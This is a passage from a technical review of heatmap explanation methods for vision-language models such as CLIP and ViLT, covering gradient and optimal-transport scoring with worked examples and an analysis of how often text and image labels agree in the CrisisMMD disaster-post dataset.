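Plain averaging gives the rafters 0.35 and the sky 0.45. Weighting by gradients gives the rafters (0.30 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.16 and the sky (0.05 + 0) / 2 = 0.025. The second head puts most of its attention on the sky, but more attention there would lower the label's score, so the rule sets the negative product to zero.

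The layers then have to be linked. As the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes, the method keeps a table of relevance that has no links between text and image at the start. It then updates this table, R, layer by layer. In a single-stream encoder the update is:

R ← R + Ā × R

Multiplying by R accounts for indirect influence. If "roofs" draws on "homes" in one layer, and "homes" drew on the rafters in an earlier one, the rafters receive some relevance for "roofs". The row of R for "roofs" can serve as a row of the score table. Unlike similarities or attention weights, these scores depend on which output someone wants to explain. They are still estimates, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change rather than the effect of removing a patch.

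CLIP needs a different calculation. Its final patch embeddings play no part in the matching score, so their gradients are zero. Zhao and colleagues go one step back, to the point where the summary token collects values from the patches:

H_j = max(0, sum over channels c of w_c × λ_j × v_jc)

H_j is the importance of patch j, and v_jc is entry c (a "channel") of its value vector. The weight w_c is the gradient of the matching score with respect to channel c of the attention output. λ_j is a loosened form of attention. CLIP's softmax puts nearly all its weight on a few patches, so Zhao and colleagues instead rescale the query-key products to run from 0 to 1.

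Using a single word as the text gives one row of the score table. The map for "holding" highlighted a person's hands, while the map for "standing" highlighted a person's legs but also some upright sticks in the snow. Grad-ECLIP can also rank the words of a caption by their importance to the match, which neither TCLIP nor plain similarity does.

Zhao and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 50,000 ImageNet photos. They removed the highest-ranked pixels in steps of 0.5% of the image, and in a second test added them step by step. After each step they recorded how often CLIP chose the right class. Of the methods they compared, Grad-ECLIP had the largest gap between insertion and deletion scores. CLIP chooses the class by its matching score, so this test measures what the prediction depended on.

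*CLIP Surgery*, an earlier method for improving CLIP's similarity maps, did about as well as Grad-ECLIP on insertion but poorly on deletion. Its maps give almost the same high score to every part of the object, so deletion does not start with the most important pixels. Such a map would still look good to a person checking whether it covers the object.

Grad-ECLIP does not apply directly to models such as ALBEF, which fuse text and image in additional layers. Chefer and colleagues' rule suits ViLT better.

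| Score | What it measures | Encoder it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | How alike the word's and patch's embeddings are | One with a common space for both, such as CLIP |
| Attention weight | The share of a head's mix that the word takes from the patch | One in which words attend to patches, such as ViLT |
| Gradient-weighted attention | The estimated effect of attention on a chosen output | A transformer with accessible gradients, such as ViLT |
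| Grad-ECLIP | The patch's estimated contribution to the match between image and text | CLIP or a similar dual encoder |

### Why CLIP's patch scores can favour the background

Cosine similarity is the simplest of these scores, but in CLIP it can highlight the wrong part of the image. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) found that the background often matched a text better than the object the text named, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), which introduced CLIP Surgery, confirmed that this was common.

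Lee and Choi trace the reversal to CLIP's training, which compares whole images with whole texts. Training pulls the summary embeddings of a photo and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, but it doesn't directly match a patch of roof to the word "roof". It affects a patch through the summary token, roughly in proportion to how strongly that token attends to the patch. Patches that contribute a lot to the summary come to resemble the text, whatever they show, while patches on the object get a weaker signal and keep more local detail.

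To check this, Lee and Choi took photos in which people had outlined an object that matched a description. CLIP divided each photo into 576 patches, which they ranked by similarity to the text's end token. Patches on the described object were concentrated near the bottom of the ranking. They were also dissimilar to the image's summary token, though less so. MetaCLIP, trained on more and better data, showed the same reversal, as did SigLIP, which uses a different training loss. Lee and Choi think the attention sink in the text encoder worsens the reversal, because the end token captures little of the words' meaning. Their explanation fits these observations, but they did not retrain a model to test it.

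They then measured how much the reversal matters by giving a segmentation model only 29 to 288 of the patches and scoring how well it outlined the described object.

| Patches kept | Average segmentation score |
|---|---|
| Highest similarity to the text | 52.7 |
| Random | 65.0 |
| Lowest similarity to the text | 66.1 |

Choosing patches by high similarity was much worse than choosing them at random. Choosing them by low similarity was only 1.1 points better than random on average, although the gain was 2.6 points with just 29 patches.

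In *AnchorPrune*, Oh and Kim (2026) made a similar comparison with LLaVA-1.5. They chose up to half of the patches by raw similarity or its negative, then filled the remaining places with patches that were both important and different from those already chosen. MME is a broad test of image understanding, TextVQA asks about writing in images, and POPE checks whether a model reports objects that are absent.

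| Patches kept | Similarity | MME | TextVQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | Not used | 1509.1 | 58.3 | 85.8 |
| 64 | Raw | 1355.8 | 56.0 | 80.2 |
| 64 | Negated | 1420.2 | 56.1 | 85.8 |
| 32 | Raw | 1245.4 | 53.7 | 74.2 |
| 32 | Negated | 1394.7 | 54.2 | 85.3 |

Negation helped a lot on MME and POPE but made almost no difference on TextVQA. The comparison has no random baseline, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing good patches and how much from avoiding bad ones. Both studies also compared patches with whole texts, but a transferred heatmap needs scores for single words.

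### Repairs for the reversal

The simplest fix is to reverse the sign of the scores. Oh and Kim do this, but they caution that raw similarity is not always inverted. If the scores were already right, as in the example table, reversing them would make the sky the best match for "roofs". Anyone using CLIP similarity should therefore check the sign on photos with outlined objects, using the same model and kind of text.

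Another approach is to filter the patches first. *[CLS] and [EOS] Tokens are not Enough for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) treats words such as "a" and "of" and background patches as noise. It keeps only the patches closest to the image's summary token. This may help classification but looks risky for heatmaps, since Lee and Choi found that patches on the described object tend to be unlike the summary token.

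CLIP Surgery changes the structure of CLIP to get better maps. Zhao and colleagues object that altering the model makes the explanation harder to interpret. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) leaves the model unchanged and splits the image's summary embedding into contributions from each patch. It adds up what each patch contributed through attention in the later layers, then compares the total with the text. The score is therefore tied to the match that CLIP computed, unlike a score based on the final patch embeddings, which CLIP doesn't use for that match.

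Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, avoid patch embeddings. They draw a small red circle at one location, embed the whole marked photo and compare it with a text such as "a photo of pointy ears". They repeat this at each location to build a map. CLIP only compares whole images with whole texts, as it did in training. The drawback is that this takes one pass per location, or 240 passes on the largest ViLT grid.

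Akash and colleagues also connect the maps to the classifier they want to explain. For each named concept, they look for a matching combination of the classifier's internal features, then use it to map the concept in new photos. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.973 when they restored the most important concepts and 0.902 when they removed them, with 1 as roughly the best possible score. FACE, whose concepts have no names, scored 0.952 and 0.939. These tests are based on the classifier's own predictions, but the classifiers read only images and a language model proposed the concepts, so applying the method to the words of a post would be a new step.

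### TCLIP and WISH

TCLIP uses raw cosine similarity without reversing the sign. It makes 25 copies of the photo, shifted in several directions, and computes a map for each. It realigns the maps, discards extreme values and averages the rest. It fits two bell curves to the scores, one for the background and one for the object, and sets a threshold where the curves cross. Patches that score below the threshold get the lowest score on the map.

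Khan and Lee tested how well TCLIP locates objects in two collections of photos. In COCO, they drew a box around the largest bright area of the heatmap and counted it as correct if it overlapped the true box enough. TCLIP was right 19.07% of the time, and Chefer and colleagues' method, which Khan and Lee call HilaCAM, was right 12.82% of the time. ScoreCAM, running on a different version of CLIP, reached 20.43% but needed 3,073 passes through the model for each heatmap, compared with 25 for TCLIP.

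Their other test used ImageNet-S, where people have outlined the objects. The second column below is the share of photos in which the heatmap's brightest point lies on the object. The third is the area where the heatmap and the outlined object overlap, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Method | Brightest point on object | Overlap with outline |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.121 | 0.001 |
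| Chefer and colleagues | 0.470 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Not reported | 0.287 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.575 | 0.347 |
| TCLIP | 0.775 | 0.382 |

All these numbers measure how well the heatmaps locate objects. Khan and Lee did not remove the highlighted patches to see whether CLIP's matching score fell. CLIP might recognise a boat largely by the water around it, and a map that covered only the boat would still score well on location.

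TCLIP's results are hard to reconcile with the reversal, because the brightest point would rarely land on the object if patches there scored lowest. TCLIP compares patches with single words instead of the end token, uses a smaller version of CLIP and averages many shifted copies. Any of these might explain the difference, but Khan and Lee did not test negated scores or test the steps separately. Neither study shows that CLIP's patch scores are always reliable or always reversed.

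Khan and Lee also show maps for words that name no object. For "a woman with her dog and cat", the map for "with" covers an area between the woman and her pets. The map for "minimalist" highlights empty space in a room. They take this as a sign of how CLIP represents abstract ideas. A simpler explanation is that fitting two curves divides almost any set of scores into high and low, so "killed" would normally get a bright area too. Without a comparison with words unrelated to the photo, their examples can't show which explanation is right.

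WISH is for models that generate text from an image. For each word, it looks for the attention heads through which the image made that word more likely. Wahba and colleagues use gradients to estimate how far the word's score at a head's layer would fall if that head's attention to the image were blocked. Blocking each of the 1,024 heads to measure the fall directly would take too long to do for every word.

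The estimate allows for the softmax. If a head can no longer attend to a patch, the patch's weight moves to other items, so the patch matters only if it helped more than they do. For each patch j, WISH computes:

C_j = A_j × (G_j − Ḡ)

A_j is the attention to the patch, G_j is the gradient of the word's score with respect to that attention, and Ḡ is the average gradient weighted by attention. WISH adds up the positive values of C_j and divides by one minus the total attention on those patches. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the rafters, with a gradient of 2, and half to a text token, with a gradient of 1. Then Ḡ is 1.5, C for the rafters is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the head's score is 0.25 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Blocking the rafters would send all the attention to the text token. If the word's score changed linearly, it would drop from 1.5 to 1, a decrease equal to the head's score of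 0.5.

WISH ranks the heads by this score and keeps those before the point where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. It makes a map from each head's positive gradients, smooths each map to remove isolated spots, and combines the maps into the heatmap using a median that gives more weight to the top-ranked heads. To avoid attention sinks, it does not multiply the gradients by attention. A patch can therefore be bright because more attention to it would have helped the word, even if the head gave it little attention.

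Wahba and colleagues tested both dependence and location on six models. To test dependence, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour, a test called deletion, and measured how much less likely the word became. They also started from a blurred photo and restored the highest-ranked pixels first. WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR, two earlier methods for explaining single words, in 40 of 48 comparisons. Its lead was smallest for single class names on ImageNet, where DEX-AR did better at deletion on three models.

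The location test compared the map of each object word with the object's outline. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3-VL, on the PASCAL VOC photos. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | Effect of deletion on the word | Overlap with the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.19 | 14.2 |
| DEX-AR | 1.54 | 14.0 |
| TAM | 1.67 | 21.8 |
| WISH | 1.99 | 30.0 |

The DEX-AR and plain attention maps overlapped with the object about equally, but deleting the pixels that DEX-AR ranked highest had a clearly larger effect than deleting those that attention ranked highest, so neither test can replace the other. WISH did well on both tests here but did not lead on a third measure, the share of a map's brightness that falls on the object.

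Wahba and colleagues also found that words such as "a" can have meaningful maps. In a caption about a woman in a green vest leading a horse, the map for the opening "A" highlights the woman and the map for the last "a" highlights the horse, in each case before the model has produced the noun. They call this look-ahead grounding. It suggests that a bright area in a word's map may correspond to the next word.

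The deletion test shows that the generated word depended on the highlighted pixels, which TCLIP's tests cannot show. But for a post about a hurricane, a map for "roofs" would explain why the model gave that word a high probability after seeing the photo, not why it chose the label "infrastructure damage". If the model gives its label in words, WISH could explain those words directly, as Wahba and colleagues did with ImageNet class names, so nobody would need to choose words from the post.

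## Scoring by optimal transport and combining the words into one heatmap

VLTCrisis computes its alignment scores with optimal transport, so the score of each word-patch pair depends on all the other pairs. Optimal transport is a good way to compare a whole text with a whole image, but its constraints fix how much total weight each patch gets regardless of what the photo shows, which is a problem for a heatmap.

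### The transport problem

Optimal transport began as an 18th-century problem about moving a heap of sand into a new shape with the least effort. Here, abstract weight moves from tokens to patches. Token i starts with weight u_i and patch j receives weight v_j, with the token weights and the patch weights each adding up to one. The transport cost C_ij of moving a unit of weight from token i to patch j is usually one minus their cosine similarity.

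The transport plan T is a table in which T_ij is the weight that token i sends to patch j. The best plan has the lowest total cost:

total cost = sum over all i and j of T_ij × C_ij

No entry can be negative. Each row must add up to the token's weight u_i, and each column must add up to the patch's weight v_j, so all of the tokens' weight is moved to the patches. The lowest total cost, called the Wasserstein distance, measures how badly the text and the image match as a whole.

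Each of the n tokens usually has a weight of 1/n, and each of the m patches a weight of 1/m. In the damaged-street example, "roofs" and "killed" have a weight of 0.5 each, and the four patches can receive 0.25 each.

| | Bare rafters | Torn roof edge | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost for "roofs" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost for "killed" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Best plan for "roofs" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
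| Best plan for "killed" | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total cost is 0.56. If the two words swapped the roof edge and the sky, it would rise to 0.70.

The matching is sensible, since "roofs" gets the two roof patches. But a heatmap needs one number per patch, and if each patch keeps its highest score, as in VLTCrisis, all four patches get 0.25. All of the weight on "killed" must be assigned to some patch, so the street and the sky score as high as the rafters and the roof edge. Using each patch's highest cosine similarity instead would have given 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.15, which is roughly the heatmap a reader would want.

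A softmax also forces a word that matches nothing to put its weight somewhere, but it can leave a patch empty. Transport cannot.

### The IPOT algorithm

An exact plan is slow to compute when there are many items. The usual shortcut, the Sinkhorn algorithm, adds a term that favours spread-out plans, weighted by a constant ε. A large ε blurs the plan, while a small ε slows the algorithm and can produce numbers too small for the computer to store.

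Xie, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *A Fast Proximal Point Method for Computing Exact Wasserstein Distance*, proposed IPOT to avoid this trade-off. It works through a series of easier problems, each of which looks for a cheap plan that is not too different from the last one:

next plan = the plan with the lowest (total cost + β × difference from the current plan)

The constant β sets how cautiously the plan changes. IPOT usually makes just one round of corrections per problem before moving on to the next, which is why its full name begins with "inexact". In full, the algorithm is:

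1. Compute G_ij = exp(−C_ij / β) for every pair, so that cheap pairs get large numbers.
2. Set every entry of T to 1 and every patch factor b_j to 1/m.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry: Q_ij = G_ij × T_ij.
4. Compute a factor for each token: a_i = u_i / (sum over j of Q_ij × b_j). This moves the rows towards their required totals.
5. Compute a new factor for each patch: b_j = v_j / (sum over i of Q_ij × a_i). This gives the columns their required totals.
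6. Set T_ij = a_i × Q_ij × b_j and go back to step 3.

With β = 0.5, the first round on the example gives this plan:

| | Bare rafters | Torn roof edge | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "roofs" | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| "killed" | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Each column already adds up to 0.25. The rows add up to 0.46 and 0.54, and later rounds bring both to 0.5. After 50 rounds, the plan is practically the same as the exact one.

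The largest entry in the first-round plan is for "killed" and the street, although their similarity is only 0.2. An entry is large when a patch matches one word much better than the others, and the street matches "roofs" poorly. Stopping IPOT early therefore doesn't recover how good each match is.

Xie and colleagues tested Sinkhorn and IPOT on two simple distributions. Sinkhorn's plans were blurred at ε = 0.1 and 0.01, and at ε = 0.0001 the algorithm had not converged after 2,000 iterations. IPOT reached the exact plan, with little visible difference between β = 0.001 and β = 0.1. As a rule of thumb, t rounds of IPOT give about the same plan as Sinkhorn with ε = β / t, so stopping IPOT sooner gives a smoother plan.

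### From UNITER to VLTCrisis

Vision-language models first used IPOT in training. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) trained a single-stream encoder on words and on image regions from an object detector. One of its training tasks was to lower the transport cost between the words and the regions, with equal weights and cosine costs. This pulls the embeddings of matching words and regions together without labels for which word matches which region.

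Chen and colleagues trained their larger model with and without this task. With it, the model ranked a correct caption first for 83.6% of photos in a retrieval test, compared with 77.5% without it. When retrieving photos from captions, the figure rose from 65.8% to 68.7%, and the score for answering questions about images rose from 73.4 to 74.0. These gains show that the total transport cost is a useful training signal, but not that the individual entries of the plan are correct, as a heatmap requires.

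Kim and colleagues adopted the task for ViLT, replacing regions with patches. They set β to 0.5, ran 50 rounds and added 0.1 times the transport cost to the loss for predicting whether a text and an image belong together. By Xie and colleagues' rule of thumb, 50 rounds correspond to ε = 0.01.

They also drew heatmaps from the plan, using 1,000 rounds (equivalent to ε = 0.0005) because this made the maps clearer. They then standardised each token's row by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and clipped the results to between 1 and 3. Any value less than one standard deviation above the token's average is therefore shown at the bottom of the scale.

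Standardising each row separately gives every token a bright area. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the photo has 240 patches. Each token has a tenth of the weight, enough to fill 24 patches. If it fills 24 patches and leaves the rest empty, its average is 0.1 of a full patch and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the filled patches get (1 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 3, the top of the scale. "Killed" would get patches as bright as "roofs" would. So Kim and colleagues' pictures can show where a word's weight went, but not whether the word had a good match.

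*VoLTA* (Pramanick, Jing and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem. In a photo with several oranges, ordinary transport treats them all alike, even if the text is about the one on the laptop. VoLTA adds a second term, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which compares relations within the text with relations within the image. If two words have similar embeddings, the patches matched with them should also have similar embeddings. This could help with a post about one damaged house in a row of houses. But VoLTA still requires every token to send all its weight and every patch to receive its full share, so a word with no counterpart in the photo must still send its weight to some patches.

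VLTCrisis uses IPOT to explain a classification. After training ViLT to predict labels and rationale words, Nguyen and colleagues compute:

h_k = maximum over rationale tokens j of IPOT(patch k, token j)

Here h_k is the heatmap's value for patch k. VLTCrisis starts from a version of ViLT already trained to lower the transport cost. But Nguyen and colleagues' own training loss has no transport term, so nothing in it preserves the alignment while the embeddings adapt to crisis posts. They also don't report β or the number of rounds.

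### When the plan makes the map flat

If only one token takes part, the plan is the same for every photo. The table then has a single row, so each column contains a single entry, and that entry must equal the patch's whole weight:

T_1j = v_j = 1/m for every patch j

When a rationale has only one token, the costs have no influence, because only one transport plan satisfies the constraints. With equal patch weights, the rationale "roofs" would give each patch in a 240-patch photo 1/240 of the total weight, whatever the photo showed. Unequal patch weights would not help, because the heatmap would only reproduce those weights, which are chosen before the matching.

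With a few tokens the map is still almost flat. An optimal plan for n tokens and m patches needs at most n + m − 1 nonzero entries, which is 245 for six tokens and 240 patches. Every patch needs at least one, which leaves five to spare, so at least 235 patches get all their weight from one token. For each of these, the maximum over tokens is exactly 1/240. Chen and colleagues list the small number of nonzero entries as an advantage because it makes the alignment easier to interpret. This helps someone who wants to know which word goes with which patch, but taking the maximum over words discards that information.

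Adding the rest of the text changes the result. Suppose that the post also contains the word "storm", which is not part of the rationale and has similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 with the four patches. Each word now has a weight of one third:

| | Bare rafters | Torn roof edge | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "roofs" | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| "killed" | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| "storm" | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
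| Maximum of "roofs" and "killed" | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

This looks more like a heatmap, with bright rafters and a dark sky, but the sky is dark because "storm" has filled it. "Roofs" has only a little weight left after filling the rafters, so the roof edge gets its 0.17 from "killed", whose similarity to it is 0.1. The roof edge and the street are equally bright, although their best similarities with the rationale words are 0.6 and 0.2.

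When the whole text is included, the number of unmarked words also affects how much of the photo is highlighted. The hurricane post has 13 words, six of them marked. If each word is one token, the marked words have 6/13 of the weight, enough to fill 111 of 240 patches. Without "in San Juan, Puerto Rico", they would have 6/8 of the weight and fill 180 patches. Tokenization also affects the highlighted area, because a word that ViLT splits into three tokens gets three times the weight of a word that stays whole.

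It isn't clear which of these cases applies to VLTCrisis. Nguyen and colleagues write that they compute scores between the embeddings of the predicted rationales and the patches, which suggests that only the rationale tokens take part. Their formula would also fit a plan for the whole text from which they read the rationale rows. Taken literally, the formula applies IPOT to one patch and one token at a time. The plan is then always the single number 1, and the cost is highest for the worst match, so taking the maximum would pick out the wrong patches. The code they promise to publish should settle this.

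If the scores are entries of a plan for the whole photo, the description must be missing another step. For a photo of 240 patches, no entry can exceed 1/240, or about 0.004, but the heatmap is supposed to run from 0 to 1. Without rescaling, VLTCrisis would treat the entire photo as unimportant.

A simple fix is to multiply each entry of the plan by the similarity of its word and patch. In *Learning Image-Text Matching with Optimal Partial Transport*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add up these products to score how well a whole caption fits an image. If the products are kept separate for each patch, the two-word example gives 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.04, which are each patch's highest cosine similarity divided by four. A single token likewise gives its cosine similarities divided by the number of patches. In these cases transport adds nothing to the simpler method. It changes the result only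 when several words suit the same patch and have to share it.

### Maximum, mean or sum

However the scores are computed, each patch's column of word scores has to be combined into one number. Taking the maximum lets a patch count as evidence if it matches any of the words. This suits a rationale such as "ripped the roofs off these homes", where a patch of roof need not also resemble "ripped". But a single mistakenly high score is enough to highlight a patch, and a longer rationale is more likely to produce one.

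The mean is less sensitive than the maximum to one bad score, but words that match nothing dilute it. For "roofs" and "killed", the mean similarities are 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.13, so the roof still stands out. If the rationale contained "roofs" and five words with the same scores as "killed", the mean would be 0.18 for both the roof edge and the street, while the maximum would stay at 0.6 for the roof edge and 0.2 for the street.

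The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of words, so the two look identical after rescaling for display. They differ under a fixed cut-off, because many weak matches in a long rationale can push the sum over it. If the rows are tokens, both the sum and the mean also count a word several times when ViLT has split it, unless its rows are merged first.

Summing or averaging a transport plan over all the transported words is useless, because each column must add up to the patch's weight. With equal weights, the resulting map is flat however many words there are. Summing only the rationale rows of a plan for the whole text gives a varied map, with values of 0.25, 0.25, 0.17 and 0 in the "storm" example. This map shows how much of each patch's weight went to the rationale. A dark patch may still match the rationale well, because the rest of its weight went to other words.

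The maximum of the raw cosine similarities seems the best default if the similarities are reliable for the model. It keeps the strength of the match, and adding unrelated words to the rationale doesn't change it unless one of them matches a patch better.

### Rescaling and cut-offs

The order of the steps matters almost as much as the rule for combining the words. Scores can be rescaled, by subtracting the lowest score and dividing by the range, either separately for each word before taking the maximum or once for the whole score table.

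| Maximum of the similarities | Bare rafters | Torn roof edge | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| After rescaling each word | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| After rescaling the whole table | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Rescaling each word's scores separately makes the street brighter than the torn roof edge, even though the street is a poor match for "killed". Rescaling the whole table together preserves the difference between the words. But if "killed" were the only rationale word, the table would have only one row, and the street would get 1 again. To leave a photo dark when nothing in it matches, a method needs a scale that does not depend on the photo or the words.

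A cut-off by rank has the same weakness. Nguyen and colleagues keep the top 25% of patches, which is always 60 of 240, even if the damage fills only ten patches or the photo shows no damage. In a photo filled with rubble, this cut-off hides three quarters of the evidence.

When a map is nearly flat, the top 25% of patches is also arbitrary. If 235 patches tie, the choice may depend on rounding errors or on the order in which the computer stores the patches. On a grid of 12 rows and 20 columns, the first 60 patches are the top three rows, which are often sky in an outdoor photo.

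Nguyen and colleagues' actual maps may well contain more information than that. People who saw only the selected patches named the correct class in 74% of cases, compared with 62% for the areas selected by RISE, which explains an image classifier by hiding random parts of the image. The test covered 20 photos that both models had classified correctly. Because it didn't compare the selected patches with a random quarter of the patches, it can't show how much the scores contributed.

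Enlarging the map adds a final distortion. ViLT's preprocessing shrinks a photo of 1,200 by 2,000 pixels to 384 by 640, so each patch covers 100 by 100 pixels of the original. Kim and colleagues draw the patches as plain squares, which shows this limit. Many heatmaps instead blend neighbouring values into a smooth picture. Halfway between the centres of two neighbouring patches scoring 0.8 and 0.2, blending shows 0.5, a value the method never computed. The scores contain no detail finer than a patch, even though the smooth outline may seem to follow the edge of a roof.

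### Letting words and patches stay unmatched

Optimal transport does not require the rules that cause the flat maps. Two papers from 2026 relax them, but neither does so to explain a classifier of posts.

Pan and colleagues use partial transport to find the right caption for a photo and the right photo for a caption. They add a "dustbin" to each side of the table of words and patches. A word that suits no particular patch can send its weight to one dustbin, an embedding of the whole image. A patch that suits no particular word can send its weight to the other, an embedding of the whole text. They discard both dustbins after solving the transport problem, so weight sent there doesn't count towards the match.

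They measured performance on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photos, by adding up six success rates, for a maximum score of 600. Adding the dustbins raised the score from 468.0 to 471.8 for one image encoder and from 509.9 to 514.5 for another. Including the whole-image and whole-text embeddings in the match without discarding them did not improve the score, so the gain seems to come from ignoring poor matches. However, the gain is small and concerns whole captions.

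Pan and colleagues also tried unequal weights for words and image parts, for example by how close each word was to the overall image embedding and each image part to the overall text embedding. No alternative was clearly better than equal weights, and one was worse by 6.9 points on the first encoder. A heatmap can still be flat when the retrieval score is good, because retrieval uses the total over all pairs.

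The dustbin may not be enough to keep a heatmap dark. Pan and colleagues compute the image's dustbin by averaging the embeddings of the image's parts. Unless that average is rescaled to length one, a word's similarity to it is the average of the word's similarities to the parts. For "killed" this is 0.14, which is lower than its similarity to the street or the sky. Some part of the image will always match a word at least as well as this unscaled dustbin does, so optimal transport may send weight from a word to the photo even when the word has no counterpart there.

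Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow*, use unbalanced transport in a model that classifies images through named concepts, such as the parts of a bird. They argue that strict rules push background regions into arbitrary matches and force concepts that are absent from the image to match something. Their version replaces the rules with penalties. It looks for the plan with the lowest value of:

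total cost + ε × D(T, u × v) + τ₁ × D(row sums of T, u) + τ₂ × D(column sums of T, v)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of weights are equal and grows as they differ more. The first penalty smooths the plan. The other two allow a token to keep some of its weight or a patch to stay partly empty, but penalize both. Very large values of τ₁ and τ₂ bring back the strict rules.

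This removes the flat map for a single word. If "roofs" and "killed" each go through the calculation alone, with ε = 0 and both τ₁ and τ₂ set to 0.2, the results are:

| | Bare rafters | Torn roof edge | Street | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "roofs", strict rules | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "killed", strict rules | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "roofs", penalties | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
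| "killed", penalties | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The map for "roofs" is now bright on the rafters, and the map for "killed" is nearly dark across the whole photo, as a heatmap requires. Rescaling each word's map afterwards would undo this. The result also depends on the penalties. With values of 100 instead of 0.2, both maps would be almost flat again, so choosing the penalties is much like choosing a cut-off for cosine similarity.

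Zhang and colleagues tested their model's parts in turn. On photos of 200 kinds of birds, accuracy was 78.3% when matching concepts by similarity, 80.3% with ordinary transport, and 84.3% with their unbalanced version. On ImageNet, the figures were 79.2%, 80.4% and 82.7%. The unbalanced version also makes background regions harder to match, so the penalties may not explain all of the gain over ordinary transport.

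Replacing cosine distance with a cost learned from marked image regions reduced the plan's error relative to the correct matches from 1.826 to 0.824 and raised accuracy on the birds to 87.4%. For crisis posts, however, learning such a cost would require people to mark regions in photos, which transferring a rationale was meant to avoid.

The accuracy figures are little evidence of how well the plan works as an explanation. Zhang and colleagues' full model uses the plan only in training, to teach a network how regions relate to concepts, and then predicts with that network. Neither paper reports whether a word with no counterpart in the photo leaves the map dark. A direct test would match a post's rationale to its own photo and to photos from unrelated posts, then compare the total weight transported from the words to the patches. With strict rules, the total is always the same. With penalties,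 it should be lower for the unrelated photos. If it isn't, either the penalties are too high or the embeddings don't separate good matches from bad ones.

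## How often the text and image of a post disagree

Words that match nothing in the photo would be a minor problem for transferred heatmaps if they were rare. VLTCrisis depends on such words being rare, since Nguyen and colleagues assume that the image supports whatever the text mentions and vice versa. Their posts come from CrisisMMD, a collection of Twitter posts about seven natural disasters in 2017. Its texts and images have separate labels, so we can count how often the two agree.

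### Separate labels for text and image

In *CrisisMMD*, Alam, Ofli and Imran (2018) paid crowd workers to label each text without its image and each image without its text. The workers first decided whether an item was informative, meaning useful for humanitarian aid. If a post's text or image was informative, they then assigned the text and the image one category each, such as infrastructure damage or rescue effort. CrisisNLP's *CrisisMMD* page, which distributes the data, lists 16,058 texts and 18,082 images. There are more images than texts because a post can have up to four images.

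Ofli, Alam and Imran (2020), in *Analysis of Social Media Data using Multimodal Deep Learning for Disaster Response*, trained classifiers that give each text-image pair one label, so they kept only pairs whose text and image had the same label. This left 12,708 pairs (70% of the images) for the informativeness task and 8,079 (45%) for the humanitarian categories.

Subtracting these pairs from CrisisNLP's totals shows that, of the 5,374 pairs that dropped out of the informativeness task, 4,431 had an informative text and an uninformative image. The other 943 had an uninformative text and an informative image.

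A transferred heatmap starts from the text, so the most relevant figure is how often an informative text comes with a photo in the same category. CrisisMMD has 11,509 informative texts, and 3,448 of them (30%) have such a photo. The rate varies a lot between categories:

| Category | Texts | Share with an image in the same category | Images | Share with a text in the same category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
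| Infrastructure damage | 1,264 | 52% | 3,928 | 20% |
| Affected individuals | 998 | 9% | 686 | 13% |
| Rescue effort | 3,293 | 31% | 2,231 | 53% |
| Other relevant information | 5,954 | 28% | 2,529 | 69% |
| Not humanitarian | 4,549 | 83% | 8,708 | 49% |

About half of the texts about damage come with a photo of damage, but only a fifth of the damage photos come with a text about damage. Alam and colleagues also noticed that the images tend to contain more information about damage than the texts. In one of Ofli and colleagues' examples, the text says only that a 6.1-magnitude earthquake rocked southern Mexico, while the photo shows immense destruction. Agreement was low for "affected individuals", which is why VLTCrisis had so few examples of that class to learn from.

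### Exclusions that are not disagreements

Some of the excluded pairs do not really disagree, because Ofli and colleagues merged similar categories only after filtering. For example, a text labelled "injured or dead people" and a photo labelled "affected individuals" counted as a mismatch, even though both labels became "affected individuals" in the final set. They also merged vehicle damage into infrastructure damage after filtering.

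Allowing only one category per item also causes false mismatches. The text of the cyclone post mentions both "4 killed" and "140 houses destroyed", but its only label is "affected individuals". If the photo had shown one of the destroyed houses, its label would have differed from the text's and the pair would have been excluded, even though the text mentions those houses.

These two problems concern only the 4,629 excluded pairs in which both text and image were informative. In the other 5,374, only the text or only the image was useful for aid, but the two can still match in content. Alam and colleagues told workers not to count banners, logos and cartoons as informative, so a text asking people to donate to a charity would be a mismatch with an image of that charity's banner. CrisisNLP also turned the label "not relevant or can't judge" into "not humanitarian", so a blurry photo could count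 as a mismatch.

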